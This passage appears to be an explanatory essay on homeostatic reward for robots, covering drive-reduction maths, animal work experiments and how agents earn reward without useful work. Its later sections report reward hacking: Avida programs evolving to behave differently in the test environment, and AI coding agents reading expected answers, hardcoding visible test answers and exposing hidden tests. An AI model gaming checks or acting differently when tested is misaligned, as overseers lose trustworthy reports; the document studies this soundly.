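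These results are about simulated agents that have access to the group's average. A robot in the arena could measure the energy in the station, but it could not work out from that alone how much its partner had done, since a low reading might mean that the partner had done little or that a lamp had recovered quickly. To use justified snobism, it would need a way to observe the other robot's work. The designer could also reward each robot separately for the lamps it put out, but would have to add a device that identified the robot at each box.

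### Work that nobody had asked for

When a robot worked alone, the wiring did a good job of matching its reward to its work. The reward was the current that a dimmed lamp no longer drew, so no person or program had to decide how much energy the robot should get. Putting out a strong lamp released more energy than putting out a weak one, and hitting a box whose lamp was already out released none. The experimenters did decide which action would release energy, since they built the boxes so that knocks dimmed the lamps. After that, the circuit set the amount, much as the energy in a slug would have set SlugBot's reward.

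Constructor University calls the boxes "a kind of working task which is paid in energy". The robots did gain energy from the task, but it existed only to give them a reason to leave the charger. Nobody outside the arena wanted the lamps dimmed, and if the experimenters had removed the lamps, the robots would have had all the energy they needed. Wawerla and Vaughan similarly distinguish Birk's robots, whose measure of success was survival, from a robot whose owner wants a job done.

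An extended version of the arena came a little closer to useful work. It included a "head", a camera on a movable mount that could see much better than the mobile robots but could not drive to the charging station, so it had to cooperate with them. Its eyesight might have been useful to the mobile robots, though they too were part of the experiment.

To make the boxes useful, a designer would have to replace the lamps with something that drains the robot's supply and that somebody else also wants stopped. One candidate would be lights left on overnight in an office that runs on solar panels and a battery. A robot that charges from the same battery would have less to draw on, and it could restore its supply by switching the lights off, which would also save the owner electricity. But the robot would have just as much reason to switch off the lights of someone working late.

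## How much work a coupled agent will do

The Brussels learning rule settled near the least work that kept a robot supplied. An agent that learns from drive-reduction reward does about the same amount. It works to keep its deficit small, and beyond that point more work brings no further reward, however much the job supplies.

### The most an agent can earn

Write D₀ for the agent's drive now, and D₁, D₂ and D₃ for its drive after one, two and three steps. Each step brings a reward equal to the fall in drive, and the discount factor γ shrinks the later rewards, so the total is

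(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, at the end of one step and at the start of the next. D₁, for example, appears as −D₁ and as +γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting all the terms this way gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

This is how Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking reward and staying near the set point are equivalent. The agent cannot change D₀, so it can raise the total only by lowering its later drives. The weights on those drives add up to 1, so the second part of the formula is an average of all future drives, weighted toward the near future.

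The example of the robot with the locked charger can be used to check this. The robot started at 50 per cent with a drive of 9, a delivery raised the drive to 16, and the charger then lowered it to 1. If the drive stays at 1 and γ is 0.9, the sum in brackets is 16 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 25. The total is then 9 − 0.1 × 25 = 6.5, the same figure as before.

A drive cannot fall below zero, so the total reward can never exceed D₀. A robot with a drive of 9 can earn at most 9, however many parcels it delivers, and it earns that much by returning to its set point in one step and staying there. A robot that gets a task reward of 1 per parcel and delivers one at every step would earn 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Its total keeps growing as the discount factor approaches 1, while the homeostatic robot's limit stays at 9.

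This result depends on discounting. If γ is 1, the middle terms cancel and the total is the first drive minus the last. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk over hills, where the net climb depends only on the start and finish. A robot that did not discount could let its battery run nearly flat every day without lowering its total, provided the battery was full at the end. With γ below 1, the later recovery no longer makes up for the shortage, so the robot has a reason to do the job today instead of next week.

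The robot also needs to lose charge steadily. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that the internal state in the original theory did not change when the agent did nothing. Such an agent had to reach its set point only once, so a coupled robot of this kind would stop working after a job or two. Laurencon and colleagues let the internal state run down continuously and showed that the identity still holds, with −ln γ in place of 1 − γ.

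### The link to reward shaping

Programmers often give a learning agent small extra rewards for making progress, a practice called reward shaping. The agent may then collect the extra rewards and neglect the job. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a kind of extra reward that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and adds γΦ(next) − Φ(now) to the reward for each move.

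If the potential is minus the drive, this extra reward is D(now) − γD(next). Drive-reduction reward then splits into two parts:

D(now) − D(next) = [D(now) − γD(next)] − (1 − γ)D(next)

The part in square brackets is pure shaping. It can speed up learning, because the agent gets credit as soon as its drive falls, but it doesn't change the best policy. The other part is a small penalty on the drive that remains after each step. In a run that never ends, this penalty alone determines how much the agent should work. At γ = 1 the penalty disappears, leaving only the shaping, so all policies are equally good. Yoshida and colleagues also mention the connection to shaping.

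Ng and his colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward will change the best policy in at least some environments. A fixed bonus for each parcel is one such reward, which is why it could get a fully charged robot to leave its charger.

### What one payment is worth

The simplest drive is the absolute distance from the set point. If an agent with a deficit of x receives a payment of k, its drive changes from x to |x − k|.

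- If k is no more than x, the payment is worth k.
- If k is more than x, the payment is worth 2x − k.

In the second case, the first x units close the deficit and the other k − x push the agent past its set point, so it gains x and loses k − x. The payment is worth nothing when k is exactly twice the deficit, and it does harm when k is larger than that. Here is what a payment of 10 is worth at different deficits:

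| Deficit | Value of a payment of 10 |
|---|---|
| 20 | +10 |
| 10 | +10 |
| 8 | +6 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 3 | −4 |
| 0 | −10 |

The owner offers the same amount of charge for the work in every row. If the robot can unplug itself when full, it avoids the harm in the lower rows, but the charge is still never worth more to it than the deficit.

A squared drive has the same break-even point, since a payment of k at a deficit of x is then worth k(2x − k). It also makes the robot dislike uncertain payments. At a deficit of 20, a sure payment of 8 is worth 256, while an even chance of 16 or nothing is worth 192 on average. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent likewise learned to prefer a steady supply to a variable one with the same average. A checker that misses half the deliveries would therefore weaken the coupling even if the owner doubled the payment to compensate.

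### Why higher pay buys less work

Suppose a robot loses 1 unit of charge every hour, whatever it does. An hour's job uses 6 more units and brings a payment of k. If the robot works a share f of its hours, it uses 1 + 6f units an hour on average and receives kf. To hold its charge steady over the long run, it needs the two to be equal, so

f = 1 / (k − 6)

| Payment per job | Share of hours worked | Jobs in 100 hours | Charge the owner supplies in 100 hours |
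|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | All | 100 | 700 |
| 8 | Half | 50 | 400 |
| 10 | A quarter | 25 | 250 |
| 16 | A tenth | 10 | 160 |

Below 7, the robot runs out of charge even if it never stops working. At 6.5, working slows the loss from 1 unit an hour to half a unit. Below 6, each job uses more charge than it brings in, so the robot lasts longest by staying idle.

The robot doesn't need the formula. Suppose the payment is 16 and the robot works or idles depending on which would leave its charge closer to the set point an hour later. It then works whenever its deficit is above 4. At a deficit of 5, a job takes it to 4 units above the set point. It then idles for nine hours until it is 5 below again, so it works one hour in ten, as in the table.

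An owner who cuts the charge a robot receives per job from 16 to 8 gets five times as many jobs done and supplies two and a half times as much charge in total. But the lower rate leaves the robot little room for bad luck. At 8, a robot with a deficit of 10 needs ten straight hours of work to recover, compared with just over one hour at 16. At 7 it can never recover, because a full day's work only covers that day's losses.

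Errors in the owner's estimates also matter more when the robot receives less for its work. If the job uses 7 units instead of the estimated 6, a robot that receives 16 units has to work a ninth of its hours instead of a tenth, a change people may not notice. A robot that receives 8 units has to work every hour instead of every other hour.

The owner can also change how much the robot works by adjusting its idle loss or its free charge. If the robot loses b units an hour when idle and receives s units an hour free, it has to work (b − s)/(k − 6) of its hours. With no free charge, doubling the idle loss, for example by using a leakier battery, doubles the work. At a payment of 8 and an idle loss of 1, half a unit of free charge an hour cuts the work from half the robot's hours to a quarter, and a whole unit cuts it to zero.

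When the reward for each unit of work is cut, an agent's work rate over the first few hours can overstate its long-term rate. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that pressed a lever for food, then cut each portion from 1 gram to an eighth of a gram. The agent waited as long as usual before pressing, was still short of food, and pressed several more times in quick succession. It then settled at a rate lower than this burst but higher than the original one.

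### Other needs, bigger batteries and late payment

A second need leaves less time for work. If the robot must spend three hours in ten cooling its motors, the lowest payment that can sustain it rises from 7 to about 7.4.

A second need can also reduce the reward for work. Laurencon and colleagues show that, when the drive is straight-line distance, progress towards one set point is worth less the further the agent is from its others. For a robot with a charge deficit of 10, receiving 5 units of charge is worth 5 if its temperature is ideal, about 3 if the temperature is 10 units off, and about 1.2 if it is 30 off. If the drive is a plain sum of squares, the same charge is worth 75 in all three cases. The choice of formula therefore affects whether overheating weakens the robot's incentive to work.

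A larger battery doesn't change the share of its hours that the robot works in the long run, as long as the robot can store all the energy it receives for each job. If it has room for only 10 of the 16 units, it has to work as though each job provided 10, for a quarter of its hours instead of a tenth. A larger battery mainly changes when the robot works. The robot can do several jobs in a row, then rest for days, and it can survive a period with no jobs. But it receives the energy only after finishing a job, so it must keep at least 7 units in reserve to avoid being stranded even when there is plenty of work.

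Discounting made the delivery robot's job not worth doing when its charger opened eight steps late. Delay also makes it harder for a robot to learn which of its actions brought the charge. Suppose the owner provides 16 units of charge for each job, but only every fifth hour, and the robot follows a fixed rule of working whenever its deficit is above 4. Starting at a deficit of 5, it works all five hours and reaches a deficit of 40. The 80 units it then receives put it 40 above its set point. A robot that had learned to expect the charge would do one job, and the 16 units would bring it exactly to the set point.

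Animals seem to rely on immediate signals to make this connection. Keramati and Gutkin discuss a 1969 experiment in which thirsty birds learned to peck a key for water, and the experimenter then switched the water to a new key. Birds that got the water by mouth soon learned to peck the new key, but birds that got the same amount through a tube into the stomach never did, although it met their need equally well. Keramati and Gutkin propose that an animal uses taste to estimate how well a drink will meet its need, before its body absorbs the water.

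A designer could give a robot a similar signal, such as a light that comes on after each delivery and reliably precedes recharging. The robot would learn to value the light, as people learn to value money.

Speed also mattered in an experiment with monkeys that worked for injections of three anaesthetic drugs. Hursh and Roma (2015), in *Behavioral Economics and the Analysis of Consumption and Choice*, compare how well the monkeys' demand for each drug held up as the work required for each injection rose. The drug that took effect in one minute scored 252, compared with 212 for the one that took ten minutes and 51 for the one that took 32 minutes. The drugs may differ in more than speed, so the comparison does not prove that speed caused the difference, but the ranking fits earlier experiments on delayed food.

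### Animals that work for food and water

Psychologists have studied couplings for decades by having animals press levers for food, a job the animals would otherwise have no reason to do. In 1980, Steven Hursh distinguished closed economies, in which the animal gets the resource only by working for it in the experiment, from open economies, in which it also gets some elsewhere. This distinction applies directly to robots. Many classic experiments were open, because the researchers kept rats at 80 per cent of their normal weight by topping up the food they earned. The rats' work therefore had little effect on how much they ate in a day.

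Hursh and Roma describe rhesus monkeys in a closed economy that had to make a set number of responses for each food pellet. As the researchers raised this requirement from 10 responses to 372, the monkeys ate less, but their consumption fell more slowly than the requirement rose, so they did more total work over a broad range of requirements. The researchers also had monkeys work for calorie-free water sweetened with saccharin while other water was available. Total work for the sweetened water generally fell as the requirement rose. A higher requirement increased total work only when the monkeys needed the reward and had no substitute for it.

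The researchers then opened the food economy slightly by giving one monkey a short period after a 12-hour work period when a single response earned each pellet. Its demand for food during the work period became two and a half times as sensitive to the number of responses required per pellet, and its work peaked at a much lower requirement than before. This is only one animal, but the change is in the direction the robot formula predicts, since charge easily obtained elsewhere reduces the amount the robot has to get from work.

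Some researchers have questioned how much the type of economy explains. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *On the distinction between open and closed economies*, experiments by Timberlake and colleagues (1987) found that pigeons' behavior depended on the ratio of work to reward, whether or not they got extra food outside the sessions. For the robot, both the ratio, set by k, and the free supply, s, matter.

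*When is it Worth Working?* describes a more recent experiment, with rats, that is closer to a robot's working life. The rats lived in cages where they could get water only by sorting images into two classes. They got about 80 per cent right and received a drop of water for each correct answer. Every few weeks, the researchers changed the size of the drops and waited until the rats' work, drinking and weight were stable. The rats did more trials when the drops were smaller, and none when they were given unlimited free water.

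So far, this matches the homeostatic robot, but the rats also drank up to three times as much when water took less work to get. A robot that held its charge at a fixed level would take in less charge when its work yielded more, because it would work less and so use less. The researchers explained the rats' behaviour with a model with just two adjustable quantities, the amount of water at which a rat has had enough and its dislike of the work. When the work yields little water, the rat stops well before it has had enough, because the next drop isn't worth the work.

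Experiments with pigeons support the idea that animals dislike the work itself. In *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior*, Kagel and Battalio (1980) first let four pigeons settle into a steady rate of work for food. They then gave each bird half of its usual food free and halved its wage, the food it earned for a given amount of work. A bird that kept working at its old rate would have eaten as much as before. All four worked less, even though this meant eating less. The result held at most of the wages they tried, but not at the very highest.

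Green, Kagel and Battalio (1987), in *Consumption-Leisure Tradeoffs in Pigeons*, confirmed it with a similar design and found that the birds cut back more when wages were lower. The researchers noted the resemblance to a negative income tax, in which the government pays people on low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more.

The homeostatic robot would respond differently. At a payment of 16, it works a tenth of its hours and receives an average of 1.6 units an hour. If the owner gives it 0.8 units an hour free and cuts the payment to 8, it still has to work a tenth of its hours to stay in balance. Its only gain from resting is the charge it saves.

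A designer could make the robot more like the pigeons by giving it a need that work makes harder to meet, such as keeping its motors at a safe temperature. Each job would then have to reduce the charge deficit enough to outweigh the heating. If each job provided little charge, the robot might stop well short of its set point and so do less work than the table above shows.

Kagel and Battalio also plotted how much a rat and a human each worked for alcohol at different rates of pay. Both curves bend backwards, so work first increases as pay rises from a very low level and then declines. The robot's curve bends similarly but much more sharply. The robot does no work for payments below 6, works every hour for payments just above 6, and works less and less as the payment rises past 7.

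### Cycles of work and refuelling

Most working robots alternate between a job and a charger. McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, studied this alternation, which they called the basic cycle, and a simple rule for deciding what to do next. The rule combines the size of each deficit with the strength of the cues that the robot can fill it, typically by multiplying the two. Suppose a robot lacks 4 units of charge and is passing the charger, a cue with strength 0.9. It also lacks 6 units of something else, for which the cue is 0.5. The products are 3.6 and 3, so the robot stops to charge, although its other deficit is larger.

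Wawerla and Vaughan object that this rule depends only on the present state and leaves out the time and energy spent switching. In the example, the robot would leave the charger as soon as its charge deficit fell below about 3.3, and soon after travelling it would need the charger again.

The rule would also need an addition to handle a coupling. A locked charger is a poor cue for charge, and the useful cue is a parcel waiting for delivery. The robot has no deficit of deliveries, so it would have to learn that the parcel leads to charge.

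Wawerla and Vaughan's robot gets its reward from the work itself. In their model, it earns 1 unit of reward for each second of work, discounted by how late the work comes. The robot has to decide how long to charge and when to stop working. They found that it should work either until it has just enough energy to reach the charger or until the battery is dead, because returning any earlier only postpones reward.

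To choose between recharging and running flat, the robot compares the value of endless work cycles with the value of one shift plus a bonus, the extra work it can do with the energy it would have used to get back to the charger. In a simulated office where the charger was about 85 seconds from the work, running flat became the better choice once the discount factor fell below about 0.9979 per second. At that rate, work loses half its value when delayed by about five and a half minutes.

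They also found that a partial charge is sometimes best. When work lost half its value in about 39 minutes, their model gave a best charging time of 1,219 seconds, which fills roughly a quarter of the battery. The best time in the simulation was 1,170 seconds.

A homeostatic robot would not make this sacrifice for a job, because a dead battery puts its drive near the maximum. This depends on how the designer writes the reward, though. If a run ends when the battery dies, drive-reduction reward counts the final drive in full, as if the robot had stayed flat forever. But suppose the designer drops the shaping part and keeps only the penalty for the remaining drive. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot stuck at a drive of 9 with no work available would receive a penalty of 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 9. If it could end the run at the next step with a drive of 16, its total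 penalty would be only 1.6, so it would have a reason to drain its own battery. With the full drive-reduction reward, ending the run would give it a reward of -7, while staying would give it 0.

### When the need is met

Satiation is the point at which a need is met and more of the resource is worthless or harmful. It seriously limits an owner with many parcels to deliver. A robot with a full battery has no reason to deliver an urgent parcel, even if the owner offers more charge. Raising the regular reward makes the robot work fewer hours. The robot also works when its battery is low, which may not be when the parcels arrive. The owner could buy more robots, so that one of them is usually short of charge, or keep each robot's reward low and accept the risk that it will run out of charge.

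The same property is a safeguard for an owner who worries about a machine doing too much. A robot with a task reward for every parcel always has a reason to deliver one more, even if that means blocking the corridor or taking parcels that nobody has sent. The homeostatic robot's total reward has a ceiling, and once its battery is full, the charge it gets for another delivery can only push it past its set point. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals stopped seeking water for this reason.

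The safeguard still works when the task reward is small. To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a fixed bonus T for eating very tasty food. They showed that, with a squared drive, a bonus of T on a portion of size K has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). The simulated animal ate more than it needed but still stopped. The delivery robot's squared drive is divided by 100. Suppose that a delivery and the recharge that follows add a net 20 percentage points of charge. If we treat the two as a single step, a bonus of 2 per delivery would have the same effect as raising the robot's set point from 80 to 85 per cent.

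However, satiation limits only how much charge the robot seeks to hold, not how much effort it might put into securing future charge, because its total also includes future drives. Keramati and Gutkin's agents act before they have any deficit. One learned to raise its body temperature when cued that an injection would soon lower it. A robot with a full battery could similarly have a reason to guard the charger or hoard parcels if it had learned that work sometimes runs out. How far it went would depend on the discount factor and on how much charge these precautions used.

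The robot also stops working when it is sated, regardless of how much work there is. If ten deliveries fill the battery and there are twelve parcels, two people will have to wait. If there are only six parcels, the robot will still need charge after the last one and will have a reason to look for another way to open the charger.

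## Getting paid without doing the useful work

A locked charger responds only to a sign of work, such as a weight on a scale, so a homeostatic robot will produce that sign in whatever way uses the least energy.

For example, a robot might clean an office and recharge at a dock. The dock weighs whatever the robot tips in and credits the robot with 10 points of charge per load. The robot can draw on this credit as needed, so a large amount never pushes it past its set point. Collecting a load of dirt from around the office uses 6 points, and the robot loses another point every hour whether or not it is working. Each load therefore gains it 4 points before the hourly loss, so it needs 25 loads in 100 hours to hold its charge steady. The table compares this with three ways to earn the same charge with less effort.

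| What the robot tips into the dock | Charge used per load | Loads needed in 100 hours | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt from the whole office | 6 | 25 | A clean office |
| Gravel from a plant pot near the dock | 1 | 11 | Nothing |
| Dirt it has emptied onto the floor and swept up again | 2 | 12 or 13 | Nothing |
| Loose dirt from the corridor | 4 | 17 | A clean corridor and filthy corners |

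A robot that got a task reward for every load would also start with the gravel, but it would move on to the dirt once the plant pots were empty. Satiation stops the homeostatic robot after 11 loads, which limits how much gravel the owner has to sweep out of the dock, but the robot has no reason to clean as long as the gravel lasts.

### Gravel on the scale

Programs that evolve by trial and error regularly find this kind of shortcut. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such surprises from researchers who had bred programs or simulated creatures by copying the ones that scored best. Karl Sims, for example, wanted creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average ground speed over ten seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, so he had to let each body settle before he started measuring.

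Another researcher scored jumping by how far a creature's lowest block rose from the ground. The winning creatures were long poles with heavy blocks on top, which toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. In a third case, a program that repairs other programs had to fix one that sorted numbers badly. The tests checked whether the output was in order. The repaired version always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

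These stories show how easily a reasonable measure can go wrong, but not how often, since the editors chose them for being surprising. They also show that an agent can exploit a checker without understanding it, as none of these programs had any concept of a test.

The most useful case for someone designing inspections is Avida, a world of self-copying programs that gain processor time by performing logical operations. Richard Lenski and colleagues used it in 2003 to study how complex abilities evolve. The simplest operations doubled a program's speed, and the hardest multiplied it by 32. A faster program makes more copies of itself, so processor time is roughly like food for an animal, though the programs have no set point and so never have enough.

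Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster so that he could study something else. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the world, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then started to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when those numbers appeared, so he no longer detected and deleted the faster mutants.

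He then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but some programs now performed the operations that increased their speed only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal world. According to Lehman and colleagues, he solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal world and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

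An owner who opens only some of the cleaning robot's loads faces both problems. The robot must not be able to tell which loads the owner will open, and the owner must open enough of them. If the owner opens a share p of the loads and refuses to pay for gravel, a load of gravel is worth 10(1 − p) − 1 points on average, while a load of dirt is worth 4. These are equal when p is one half, so the owner would have to open half the loads.

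A fine lets the owner inspect fewer loads. If the dock also takes back 40 points for each load of gravel the owner finds, the average value of gravel falls to 9 − 50p, and inspecting one load in ten is enough. But a fine of 40 would leave a robot with 30 points unable to reach the dirt, so an inspector who mistakes a load of grit for gravel could put a robot that had done its job out of action.

The owner could also set a job that a robot can complete only by cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses this method on AI programming agents, which are language models that write and run code. The researchers gave each agent a problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed, and told it to report the problem if it could not finish the task as specified. An agent that passed the test must have done something other than solve the problem.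 The cleaning robot's owner could send it to a freshly vacuumed room and see whether it came back with a full load. An honest robot would use some charge on the trip and gain nothing, unless the owner also rewarded it for returning empty.

### Making a mess to clean it up

A robot can empty its container onto the floor and sweep the dirt up again to get another reward. A better scale would not prevent this, because the load is real dirt that the robot did collect from the floor. The problem is that the reward is for collecting dirt, which the robot can do as often as it likes with the same dirt.

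The best-known example is a dolphin named Kelly, described in the Guardian in 2003. Trainers at the Institute for Marine Mammal Studies in Mississippi gave their dolphins a fish for each piece of litter they handed in, to help keep the pools clean. Kelly was said to hide paper under a rock and tear off a piece whenever a trainer came by. This is plausible, since a small piece got the same reward as a large one. But the story is a newspaper's account of what trainers saw one animal do, with no counts and no test of whether she tore the paper to get more fish. Rewarding the dolphins by the weight of the litter would have removed the incentive to tear paper but not the incentive to hoard it.

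Simulated agents provide firmer examples. In their work on reward shaping, Ng, Harada and Russell describe a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It received a reward for moving towards the goal and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a similar case in which a boat circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race.

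The bicycle problem can be solved exactly by penalizing the agent as much for moving away as it is rewarded for moving closer. A full circle then brings no net reward. The owner of the cleaning robot could likewise deduct 10 points for every load of dirt that appears on the floor. The robot would lose 10 points by emptying its container and regain them by sweeping up the dirt, for a net loss of the 2 points it had used.

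The deductions also penalize the robot for messes people make. Suppose people bring in 25 loads of dirt every 100 hours. A robot that cleans up all of it earns 250 points but loses them all to deductions. It has nothing left to cover the 250 points it used, so it runs down even though the office is spotless. To prevent this, the dock would have to identify who made each mess.

The owner could instead reward the robot for the state of the floor. At 2.5 points for every hour that the whole floor is clean, the robot would earn the same 250 points in 100 hours, just what it needs. It would gain nothing by emptying its container. Similarly, a Brussels robot gained nothing by hitting a box whose lamp was already out.

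Rewarding a state, such as a clean floor, has its own drawbacks. The owner needs a sensor that covers the floor instead of a scale in the dock, and the robot also earns points when the floor would have been clean anyway. Over an empty 48-hour weekend, it would earn 120 points and lose only 48 by standing still. The remaining 72 points would let it stand still for another three days while the office got dirty. If it could learn that people bring in dirt, it would also have a reason to block the doorway.

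Natural couplings are vulnerable too. A robot that lived on slugs, as SlugBot's designers hoped, could not feed itself by collecting stones instead, because stones yield no gas. But it would need a continuing supply of slugs, so if it planned far enough ahead, it would leave some to breed, even though the farmer wants none left.

### What the scale leaves out

The robot that cleans only the corridor does the part of the job that brings in the most charge for the energy used, without faking or manufacturing anything. The owner's scale weighs the dirt but doesn't register whether it came from the corridor or the corners.

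In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Their central point is that effort on one part of a job competes with effort on the others. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on whatever the tests leave out.

For a small numerical case, suppose a human cleaner spends *a* hours a week on floors, where the employer can weigh the dirt, and *b* hours on corners, which nobody checks. The cleaner takes pride in both, worth 6 for each hour. The effort costs (a² + b² + ab)/2, so every hour on one part makes an hour on the other more tiring. The employer adds a bonus for each hour's worth of floor dirt. The cleaner does best where one more hour on either part would bring in just what it costs:

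6 + bonus = a + b/2 for the floors

6 = b + a/2 for the corners

Suppose also that an hour on the corners is worth 3 to the employer and an hour on the floors 1.

| Bonus | Hours on floors | Hours on corners | Value to the employer, before paying the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

With the bonus, the cleaner works 12 hours instead of 8, but the employer ends up with less. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important part of the job is hard to measure, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus. Employers can also give the measurable work to one person and the rest to another.

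A homeostatic robot takes no pride in its work, so we replace both sixes with zeros. The robot then does no work without a bonus, and with any bonus it spends every working hour on the floors. It had no reason to clean the corners even before the bonus, so the bonus doesn't draw it away from them. A fixed wage doesn't help either, because it recharges the robot whether or not it works.

A larger bonus makes the human cleaner spend more time on the floors, but a larger payment makes the robot work less, because it stops once it is sated. Raising the payment from 10 to 16 points per load cuts the loads it needs in 100 hours from 25 to 10. This helps if the measured work damages something, for example if the robot scuffs the skirting boards on every trip. The robot still doesn't clean the corners, because it spends the hours it saves standing still.

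It could get the corners cleaned if the designer also gave the robot a small task reward for cleaning them. At 16 points a load, with each load taking an hour, the robot would have 90 hours out of 100 when it didn't urgently need charge and could pursue the smaller reward. At 7 points, it would have to spend every hour collecting loads and never reach the corners. So satiation weakens the multitask effect, but only in an agent that has some other reason to do the unmeasured work. For that agent, the owner should award generous points for the measured part, which is nearly the opposite of the advice for the human cleaner.

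*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between AI programming agents' performance on the checked and unchecked parts of a job. Its 30 large programming tasks ranged from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see and run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set checked whether the same features worked in combination, as the instructions also required. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and joining tables separately, while a hidden test might check both at once.

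Every model learned to pass nearly all the visible tests. They passed a smaller share of the hidden tests, and the gap grew by about 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. Letting the agents keep revising did not reliably close the gap, and in several set-ups the worst cases got worse. One agent, asked to write a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), produced 2,900 lines that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

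Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it is probably due to lack of skill. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if they were trying to write a working program and failing. The cause makes little difference to the owner, since the visible tests pass in both cases.

Besides using hidden tests, the owner could delay the reward. Neglected corners often show up later as mould or complaints, so the owner could release the charge a day after the work if nobody has complained. At a discount factor of 0.9 an hour, 10 points of charge that arrive 24 hours late are worth only 0.8 to the robot, less than the 6 points it uses to collect the load. At 0.99, they are worth about 7.9, which is still more than it uses. The robot also loses 24 points while it waits, so it needs a reserve before its first day of work. Releasing part of the charge at once and the rest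 later would reduce both problems, but the robot could still get the first part without doing the useful work.

A person could instead inspect the room and decide whether it is clean. People notice corners, smells and scratches that nobody thought to measure, but their time costs money, and they judge by what they can see. Rogero mentions a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover in front of it, which looked like grabbing to the person watching. Similarly, a cleaning robot that depended on the office manager's approval might learn to clean the manager's own corridor thoroughly and neglect other areas.

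### When the need disrupts the work

In the cases so far, the agent got what it needed while the owner lost out. Animals sometimes fail in a way that leaves both sides worse off. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) reported a series of failures from their business training animals for shows and displays, which had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species.

A raccoon learned to drop a coin into a metal box for food, though it had trouble letting go of the coin. When it had to deposit two coins at a time, it spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in the box. The rubbing got worse even though it earned no food. Pigs that had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank worked quickly at first. Over weeks or months, one pig after another began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them around with its snout and tossing them in the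 air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and did not get enough to eat.

The trainers first thought that the pig was not hungry enough, so they made it hungrier, and the behaviour got stronger. They concluded that the animals were drifting towards what their species does with food. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, and pigs root for food. The animals had come to associate the coins so closely with food that they treated them like food.

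In another display, a chicken only had to stand on a platform for 15 seconds to be fed. More than half the chickens scratched at it the whole time, making over 10,000 unnecessary movements in about three hours of performing a day. The trainers gave up on the display they had planned and advertised a dancing chicken instead.

Breland and Breland give few numbers and chose their examples "more or less at random" from many failures, so we cannot tell how common the problem was. A newly built robot has no instincts to drift towards, but its designer may program it to approach anything that signals charge, or it may learn to. The Brussels robots already drove towards lamps as well as the charger. If a robot starts to treat its parcels as it treats its dock, withholding charge to make it work harder may strengthen the wrong behaviour, as withholding food did with the pig.

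### How often AI agents fool their checkers

Nobody seems to have measured how often robots get power from a dock without doing the useful work. The best current figures come from AI agents that do programming and research tasks scored by automatic tests. Researchers call passing the test without doing the task as intended "reward hacking". The figures from 2026 range from under 1 per cent to more than half.

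Two of the lowest rates of reward hacking are from November. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, used another AI model to review 500 successful attempts at programming tasks and judged 24 (4.8 per cent) to be reward hacking. In eight, the agent had read the expected answer in the files that set up the task. In others, it had copied the fix from the public project the task was based on, or downloaded the benchmark's solution. Treating the 24 as failures lowered the model's success rate from 70.2 to 66.9 per cent. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) found only 17 cases in 2,300 successful attempts.

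Rogero cites a June audit by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Cursor reviewed 731 attempts by the model Claude Opus 4.8 Max and judged that in 63 per cent of the successful ones, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared several models on 97 tasks. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models reached their answers without doing the work in about one run in eight, and GPT-Sol did so in half. Most often in these cases, the agent gave a correct value that did not appear in anything it had run or read.

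Cheating rates depend on the model, the task and the definition of cheating. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Rogero reports that models that behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions, and that studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more.

A checker that accepts faked work also misleads the owner about what the agent can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the length of programming tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same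 way, for example by slipping code that revealed the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions.

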